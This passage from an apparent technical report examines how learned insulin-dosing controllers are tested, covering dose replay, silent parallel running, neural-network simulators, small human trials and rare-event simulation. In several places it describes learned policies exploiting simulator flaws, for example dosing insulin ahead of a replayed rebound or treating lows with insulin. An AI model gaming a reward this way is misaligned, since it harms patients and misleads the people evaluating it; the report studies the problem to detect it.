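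The table shows this record recalculated with different insulin doses. To keep the sums simple, we assume that half of any change to the starting dose takes effect in each 90-minute period, and that a dose at 90 minutes takes full effect by three hours.

| Change to the recorded insulin | Replay at 90 minutes | Replay at 3 hours | At 3 hours if the person eats only when low |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 100 | 100 |
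| 2 units more at the start | 25 | 20 | Unknown, because the person would eat sooner and perhaps eat more |
| 2 units less at the start | 105 | 180 | 105 |
| 2 units less at the start, then 2 more at 90 minutes | 105 | 100 | 25 |

With 2 more units of insulin at the start, the replay predicts a life-threatening low. A conscious person would probably have eaten well before glucose reached 25, but the replay keeps the snack at its recorded time and size. With 2 fewer units, the low never happens, but the replay still includes the snack, so the cautious controller appears to have let glucose rise to 180.

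The last row shows the most dangerous case. The controller avoids the low, then gives 2 units more than the record at 90 minutes, just in time for the snack. The replay ends at 100, which looks perfect. In real life, without the low there would be no snack to offset the insulin, so glucose would fall to 25. A controller that waits for glucose to rise before dosing would avoid this mistake. A policy trained on replayed days might instead exploit this artifact of the replay by learning that a rise often follows a steep fall and giving insulin in advance.

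Replay preserves many effects that simulators omit. A long walk appears as negative added glucose, and a falsely low sensor reading appears as a sudden fall and recovery. But replay doesn't capture how those conditions change the effect of extra insulin. If exercise raises insulin sensitivity by a third, 2 extra units lower glucose by about 107 mg/dL, while a replay with the usual sensitivity setting subtracts only 80 mg/dL.

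### How far the doses can move

A replay with the recorded doses reproduces the recorded glucose exactly, whatever sensitivity the researcher assumes, because the added glucose absorbs any error. That perfect match is no evidence that the method works for other doses. In the simplest case, the error is

error = change in active insulin × (true sensitivity − assumed sensitivity)

If the true insulin sensitivity is 60 mg/dL per unit and the setting is 40, changing the insulin dose by 0.1 units causes an error of 2 mg/dL, and changing it by 2 units causes an error of 40 mg/dL.

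Vettoretti (2017), in *Type 1 diabetes patient decision-making modeling for the in silico assessment*, examined this limit for an earlier replay technique, the net effect method of Patek and colleagues. The method uses a linear patient model, with ten of its thirteen parameters fixed at population averages, to calculate the glucose input that would explain the recorded readings. Like the simpler calculation, it assumes that this input would stay the same if the insulin changed.

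Patek and colleagues had tested the replay method on basal changes large enough to shift average glucose by 10 or 20 percent. The replayed glucose differed from the UVA/Padova simulator's by about 5 percent for the 10 percent shift and 8 percent for the 20 percent shift. Vettoretti also tried changing existing boluses, adding new ones and adding rescue carbohydrate, and concluded that the method is valid only for small adjustments of basal insulin. Vettoretti notes that Kovatchev and colleagues had already used the method with recalculated and added boluses on records from 56 people.

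A learned controller that takes over all insulin delivery goes well beyond small basal adjustments. The safe range for real patients may be narrower still, because both tests treated the UVA/Padova simulator as the truth. They measured the error from simplifying the simulator's equations, but not the error from anything the simulator omits.

More detailed models may extend the range. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* describes ReplayBG, which fits a nonlinear model to each stretch of a person's data and then reruns that stretch with other doses. Deichmann and colleagues used their own model to replay one participant's day with the lunch bolus halved and with it increased by 50%. The predicted glucose curves moved apart in the expected directions and had almost converged again after dinner.

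Such results are plausible, but the participant took only one bolus at that lunch, so nobody knows what the other two doses would have done. Testing the prediction would require giving the same person different doses on comparable days. *Digital Twin Applications in Diabetes Management*, a scoping review, covers models tailored to individual patients, including replay tools. It includes ten studies that validated such models with retrospective data, nine with simulation and four with clinical trials, and some used more than one method.

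### Running a new controller in silence

Screven and colleagues also used a check that doesn't require predicting glucose. From March to December 2025, they ran the old version of Trio's dosing algorithm and their new, corrected translation side by side on eight users' systems. Both received the same real inputs, but only the old version controlled the pump. The software recorded every case where their outputs differed by more than a small tolerance.

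The comparison covered 736,480 algorithm calls.

| Part of the algorithm | Calls | Differing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin still active | 328,146 | 0.43% |
| Carbohydrate absorption | 194,042 | 0.01% |
| Final dosing decision | 184,765 | 0.07% |
| Estimate of insulin sensitivity | 29,527 | 1.22% |

In 95 cases, the two versions disagreed about whether the person had more or less active insulin than the basal rate would provide. Such an error can lead the algorithm to give insulin the person doesn't need.

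To see whether differences like these could grow, the team chose the 100 largest disagreements from each of the two parts of the algorithm that estimate active insulin and insulin sensitivity. From each one, they replayed 24 hours with 20 different traces of added glucose. At least 99 percent of the paired glucose values fell in the two lowest-risk zones of a clinical error grid. In one case the team examined closely, a bug led the old version to give an extra half-unit bolus.

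The replay can be used to compare two nearly identical controllers. Both receive the same added glucose, so many of its errors affect them equally. Screven and colleagues warn that this no longer holds if the controllers give drastically different doses, because the linear calculation can't predict responses such as the liver releasing glucose during severe hypoglycemia. They say the method tests expected deviations and does not simulate catastrophic failures.

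Trio's algorithm follows hand-written rules, so these results provide no direct evidence about learned policies. But silent running would be a good way to test a learned policy, because it would expose the policy to real exercise, late meals and sensor faults, and show how often its proposed dose differs from the one the patient receives. If the policy proposed 3 units during a rebound from a false sensor low, researchers could find that dose before anyone received it.

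Silent running can't show how the new controller's doses would affect the patient's glucose, which still reflects the old controller's doses. A policy that gives slightly too much insulin at every step might never give a single dose that looks alarming. People also adapt to their controllers, so records made under one controller may not show how the same people would manage with another. Trio users, for example, adjust their settings over weeks to suit the algorithm's behaviour, including its bugs.

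### Simulators trained on patient records

Researchers can train a neural network on patient records and use it as the simulator, instead of adding missing physiology equation by equation. In principle, the network could learn the effects of exercise or illness without anyone modelling them. Emerson, McConville and Guy (2023), in *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management*, found that such a network can predict glucose accurately while wrongly modelling insulin as raising it.

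The data came from 18 users of home-built closed-loop systems who had donated a combined 19 years of records. The network predicted glucose five minutes ahead. Its median error was 3.5 mg/dL lower than the Hovorka model's and 1.9 mg/dL lower than that of a hybrid model whose design forces insulin to lower glucose and carbohydrate to raise it.

The researchers then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, to see what the network had learned. Insulin lowered predicted glucose about 45 to 55 minutes after a dose, but its net effect over the full four hours was to raise it. Carbohydrate lowered the prediction at some delays, most clearly at 50 and 95 minutes.

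A likely explanation is the way people record their treatment. They usually take large insulin doses with meals, so in the data a large dose is also a sign that glucose is about to rise. They often don't log the 15 to 20 grams of carbohydrate they eat to treat a low, so glucose appears to recover by itself. The network's advantage over the Hovorka model was largest during lows, at 5.5 mg/dL, and the researchers suspect the network had adapted to these unrecorded snacks.

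Testing on held-back records from the same people doesn't reveal the mistake, because those people follow the same habits in the held-back records. Data from a clinical trial don't necessarily solve the problem either. Emerson and colleagues cite earlier work by Kushner and colleagues in which networks trained on trial data were also highly accurate but got the effects of insulin wrong.

No controller was trained in this simulator, so the study shows only an opportunity for exploitation, though a serious one. If the network predicts that glucose will rise after a low regardless of the insulin dose, a policy can give insulin during the low without losing reward. If the network predicts that insulin raises glucose, the policy may learn to treat lows with insulin.

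Real records didn't solve the exercise problem in this study. The researchers found about 6,600 notes about activity, food, alcohol and caffeine, 70 percent of them about exercise, but adding labels for exercise and fatty meals did not improve the predictions. The researchers suggest that the notes were too few or lacked detail. Forcing the correct direction of effect, as the hybrid model does, would prevent the worst error, but the model could still underestimate how much an extra unit of insulin lowers glucose.

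### Treatments that never fail

Rare treatments create another problem for learned simulators. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) discusses GYMIC, a simulator of sepsis, the life-threatening response to infection. Its developers trained a neural network on intensive-care records. The simulator describes the patient with 46 numbers and offers 25 treatment choices, covering fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The main reward depends on whether the patient leaves intensive care or dies.

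Some treatments occurred only a few times in the records, and every patient who received them survived. In GYMIC, these treatments became guaranteed cures, although in reality they can be very harmful. Liventsev and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a sample that was too small and unrepresentative.

Such perfect records often occur by chance. If 80 percent of patients survive regardless of treatment, there is a 51 percent chance that all three patients given a particular treatment will survive. Among 20 treatments each given to three patients, about ten would have no deaths, and a learning algorithm will tend to choose those. For insulin, the equivalent would be an unusually large correction dose that three people happened to take shortly before eating.

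GYMIC's developers proposed an extra penalty for strong treatment, which would steer a policy towards low doses. Liventsev and colleagues consider this necessary, but point out that it builds the designers' view of good care into the simulator. A more direct safeguard for insulin would be to report, for each dose the policy prefers, how many recorded cases include that dose in a similar situation. If there are only three, even a good simulated result is very weak evidence about that dose.

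## Human trials and how many patient-days they need

A human trial gives people the doses the controller chooses and measures the effects, which is impossible with recorded data. It can also expose the controller to real exercise, irregular meals and sensor faults, if the protocol allows them. Few insulin controllers trained by reinforcement learning have reached human trials, and no published trial appears to have tested whether its controller relied on a flaw in a glucose simulator.

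Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning across medicine, published from 2016 to 2026. Only three included a prospective trial in people, while 45 relied entirely on retrospective data and two used a simulated environment. Both simulator studies and one of the human trials concerned insulin. The other two trials tested deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. The review excludes controllers that learn by trial and error in a simulator, because their training isn't offline.

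### Trials in type 2 diabetes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, report the insulin trial in that count. They developed their policy from the hospital records of 12,981 patients, not from a glucose simulator. They first trained a network to predict how a patient's glucose would change, then trained the policy on that network's predictions, with a penalty for departing from the doses physicians had chosen.

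In the trial, 16 hospital patients in Shanghai used the policy for up to five days. Their average fingerstick glucose fell from 200 mg/dL in the first 24 hours to 155 in the last, and time in range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 percent. Time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, at 1.2 and 1.3 percent, and nobody had severe hypoglycemia.

The trial had no control group, and glucose often improves in hospital anyway, with regular meals and daily attention to insulin. When Wang and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that clinicians adjusting the insulin themselves would lower glucose by about 45 mg/dL, which is also the fall they observed with the policy.

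*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled trial that randomly assigned 149 hospital patients to insulin doses set by a computer system or by senior physicians. Time in range was 76.4 percent with the system and 73.6 percent with the physicians, which met the trial's standard for the system being no worse. Some of the same researchers worked on both trials, but Ying and colleagues don't describe their system as reinforcement learning and cite a different paper for its algorithm, so their trial may not have tested the kind of controller this report examines.

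### Trials in type 1 diabetes

A research group in Bern has tested a learned insulin advisor in the UVA/Padova simulator and then in people. The system, called ABBA, recommends basal and bolus doses and keeps adapting to each user's data. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes a test on 100 virtual adults, in which hypoglycemia fell from 2.5 to 1.0 percent over 13 weeks while time in range stayed above 85 percent.

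The ARTORG Center's *AI for personalized diabetes management* reports that a first feasibility study in adults who inject their insulin supported further clinical evaluation. The summary gives no glucose outcomes to compare with the simulated ones. The center's *Adaptive Diabetes Management* reports that a larger study is under way at several hospitals.

The University of Virginia is testing a component, trained by reinforcement learning, that adds "bolus priming" to AIDANET, its existing closed-loop algorithm, which doses insulin automatically. TrialX's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming* describes a randomized crossover trial in which each participant uses AIDANET both with and without the new component. BiotechHunter's listing of the same trial gives a planned enrollment of 16 and a completion date of July 2025. No results appear to be public yet, and it is unclear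 whether the training used the UVA/Padova simulator. In *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, UVA Health invites adults to join a longer study of about nine weeks.

| System | People using it | Time on the system | Source of the policy | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16, type 2 | Up to 5 days | Hospital records | Physician, twice a day |
| Ying and colleagues | 75, type 2 | 5 days | Hospital records | Physician, once a day |
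| ABBA | Adults, type 1 | Not stated | Simulator tests, then each user's data | Not stated |
| AIDANET with bolus priming | 16 planned, type 1 | 18 hours in a hotel, then a week at home | Reinforcement learning, data unclear | Not stated |

Other neural networks have dosed insulin in people, but not all of them learned from a reward. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomized trials up to July 2026 and found seven. One trial, in six adults, tested a version of AIDANET that runs on a small neural network. The network was trained to imitate the original algorithm, so it had no simulated reward to exploit. In the trial, 99 percent of its small automatic doses were within about 0.03 units of the original's.

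### How much of real life the trials let in

Wang and colleagues served standard meals at the usual times and scheduled no physical activity. Their policy used about seven fingerstick readings a day, and the physicians ignored the CGM data when approving doses. The trial therefore did not test the policy with exercise, irregular meals or CGM faults, the conditions that glucose simulators represent worst.

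Ying and colleagues allowed snacks and usual activities, but their patients were still on hospital wards, and their physicians also ignored the CGM. Both trials involved type 2 diabetes, in which the body usually still makes some insulin. Adjusting a few injections a day under those conditions is much easier than dosing every five minutes in type 1 diabetes.

The week at home in the Virginia trial is a better opportunity. Participants will presumably go for walks, eat late and sleep on their sensors. Because the trial is a crossover, researchers can also measure how much the learned part improves on plain AIDANET in the same person. They could then simulate both versions and compare the improvement in simulation with the improvement in people. If the learned part added 8 percentage points of time in range in simulation and only 1 in people, the gap wouldn't identify the cause, but researchers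 could start by examining the doses that preceded real lows.

### What safeguards hide

Participants need protection from bad doses, but that protection can prevent the behaviour researchers want to study. Suppose a policy trained without simulated exercise learns to give 6 units after lunch, and the pump limits each dose to 3. If the person then goes for a walk, 3 units might cause a mild low. The full 6 units would have lowered glucose by at least another 120 mg/dL in someone like the average virtual adult. The trial would show that the capped system is reasonably safe, but not that the policy had learned a dangerous dose. Testing the capped system is appropriate if the finished product keeps the cap.

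In Wang and colleagues' trial, the policy could recommend from 1 to 40 units of insulin. People with type 2 diabetes often need large doses, but 40 units is nearly a full day's insulin for the average adult in the 2013 UVA/Padova simulator. A limit that high prevents few overdoses, so the physician was the main safeguard.

Physicians adopted 90.2 percent of the recommendations and rejected the rest. If the rejected doses were the dangerous ones, the good safety record is partly due to the physicians. Their check mattered because the reward gives the minimum score of −1 to any glucose below 70 mg/dL, so the policy is penalized no more for a value of 40 than for one of 69.

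A high acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. Physicians in Ying and colleagues' trial accepted 752 of 760 recommendations, which may mean that the doses were good or that the physicians had grown used to agreeing.

Researchers can recover some of the hidden information by recording the doses the policy proposes, as in a silent parallel run. If the policy often proposes doses above its cap, it depends on the cap for safety.

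### Twenty failures in 9,000 runs

The worst failures may be too rare for a small trial to catch. Fox and colleagues tested policies they had adapted from one virtual patient to another, and glucose fell below 5 mg/dL in 20 of 9,000 simulated ten-day runs. The first five test seeds, which covered 450 runs and more than 12 simulated years, contained none of these failures.

A clean record of that length is not surprising. The overall rate is one failure in 450 runs, so 450 runs should contain one on average. The chance that they contain none is

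(1 − 1/450)⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.37

For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the number of runs *n* must satisfy

(1 − 1/450)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 1,350

That is 13,500 patient-days, or 37 patient-years.

Failure rates per simulated day were similar in Fox and colleagues' three-day and ten-day runs. The three-day runs produced only 5 failures, a stated rate of 0.05 percent, which implies roughly 9,000 runs and one failure in about 5,400 days. The ten-day runs had one failure in 4,500 days. Fox and colleagues concluded that longer runs fail more often, but the total number of patient-days seems to matter more than the length of each run.

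The table shows the same calculation for the human trials. The last column uses the standard approximation that if no events occur in *N* patient-days, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*N* per day, with 95 percent confidence.

| Trial or test | Patient-days | Chance of seeing a failure at Fox and colleagues' rate | Highest event rate that fits a record of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 80 | 2% | 1 in 27 days |
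| AIDANET with bolus priming, as planned | About 120 | 3% | 1 in 40 days |
| Ying and colleagues | Up to 375 | 8% | 1 in 125 days |
| Fox and colleagues, first five seeds | 4,500 | 63% | 1 in 1,500 days |
| 1,350 ten-day runs | 13,500 | 95% | 1 in 4,500 days |

Wang and colleagues recorded no severe hypoglycemia, which would therefore be compatible with one episode per patient every four weeks. The true rate was probably much lower, but 80 patient-days are too few to show that.

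Comparing two controllers on rare failures takes far more data. In Fox and colleagues' main test, 0.12 percent of runs failed under PID and 0.07 percent under the learned policy. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would need about 60,000 ten-day runs, or around 1,600 patient-years, per controller.

### Patients who differ, and patients who eat

The figure of 37 patient-years assumes that runs are independent and all have the same chance of failure. Fox and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, because one virtual patient, adult#009, consistently had the highest failure rate across their experiments.

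If failures cluster in a few patients, a trial should follow more people for less time each. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 20 failures came from one of the 30 virtual patients. That patient would fail in 20 of 300 runs, or 6.7 percent, and the others would never fail. If one person in 30 has the same risk, a trial of 16 people has a 58 percent chance of including nobody at risk, however long it lasts. Following 1,350 people for ten days each would still give about a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, compared with about 68 percent for following 37 people for a year, which takes about the same number of patient-days.

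Unlike the virtual patients, most people eat when their glucose is low, so the same doses should cause fewer extreme lows in people. Observing one in a trial would therefore take more than 37 patient-years.

Researchers can't ethically let a participant's glucose fall to 5 mg/dL, so they have to count milder and much more common events, such as readings below 54 mg/dL. If a policy caused one extra event every 50 patient-days, 150 patient-days would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Researchers should also count the snacks that people eat to treat or prevent lows. Otherwise a policy that gives too much insulin could look safe because participants keep correcting its mistakes.

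### Making rare failures common in simulation

Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs by choosing dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for that choice. If *p*(*x*) is the normal probability of a situation *x* and *q*(*x*) is the probability with which the program selects it, the estimated failure rate is

failure rate ≈ average over runs of [(1 if the run fails, otherwise 0) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

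Suppose a patient eats a very large dinner on 1 night in 100, and the program simulates such dinners on 1 night in 10. Each simulated large dinner then counts as a tenth of a night. If 1,000 simulated nights include 100 large dinners and 30 of them lead to a low, those lows count as 30 × 0.1, or 3 per 1,000 nights. Ordinary simulation would give the same estimate on average, but from about 3 lows instead of 30, so it would be much less precise.

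*In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied rare-event simulation to overnight lows in the 2008 UVA/Padova model. It varied the evening meal, the length of the overnight fast and 61 physiological parameters for one virtual child, one adolescent and one adult. The program simulated 1,000 nights, selected the 1 percent with the lowest glucose, shifted its sampling towards similar nights, and repeated the process.

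The resulting program sampled 2 to 10 times as many hypoglycemic nights as ordinary simulation did, and the variance of its estimates was 2 to 4 times smaller. If the same gain in sampling applied to Fox and colleagues' failures, about 135 to 675 runs would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, instead of 1,350. The smaller variance would reduce the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of only 2 to 4.

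Simulation is fast enough for testing a single policy. O'Kelly and colleagues' simulator ran 72,000 times faster than real time, so simulating 37 patient-years would take about four and a half hours. The method is more useful for comparing many policies, or for studying failures much rarer than those in Fox and colleagues' study.

The search can't find failures that the simulator can't produce. O'Kelly and colleagues mention that a patient's insulin sensitivity may be much higher the day after a marathon, but their model contains no exercise and lets each parameter vary over only a tenth of its range in the patient's age group. The 2008 equations also understate insulin's effect at low glucose, which would distort the estimated rate of severe lows however many nights the program samples. The search can also miss failures that the simulator can produce. In these experiments it concentrated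 on overeating, which could leave other causes of low glucose poorly explored.

### What the FDA asks of a model

The FDA's 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, describes how a device developer should justify relying on simulated results. The developer first states the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role, called its context of use. The developer then judges the risk of relying on the model, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The greater the risk, the stronger the evidence should be that the code solves its equations correctly and that its predictions match real measurements under relevant conditions.

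For a learned insulin controller, a wrong decision could be fatal. The simulator also has a large influence if it supplies both the training and the safety test, though a careful human trial afterwards would reduce it. The relevant conditions would have to include the doses the policy actually gives, over whole days rather than only the single meal that the 2008 acceptance covered.

The guidance applies to models built on physical or physiological principles, such as the UVA/Padova simulator, and excludes standalone machine-learning models. It would therefore not cover a network that learns to predict glucose from hospital records, like the one Wang and colleagues used to train their policy.
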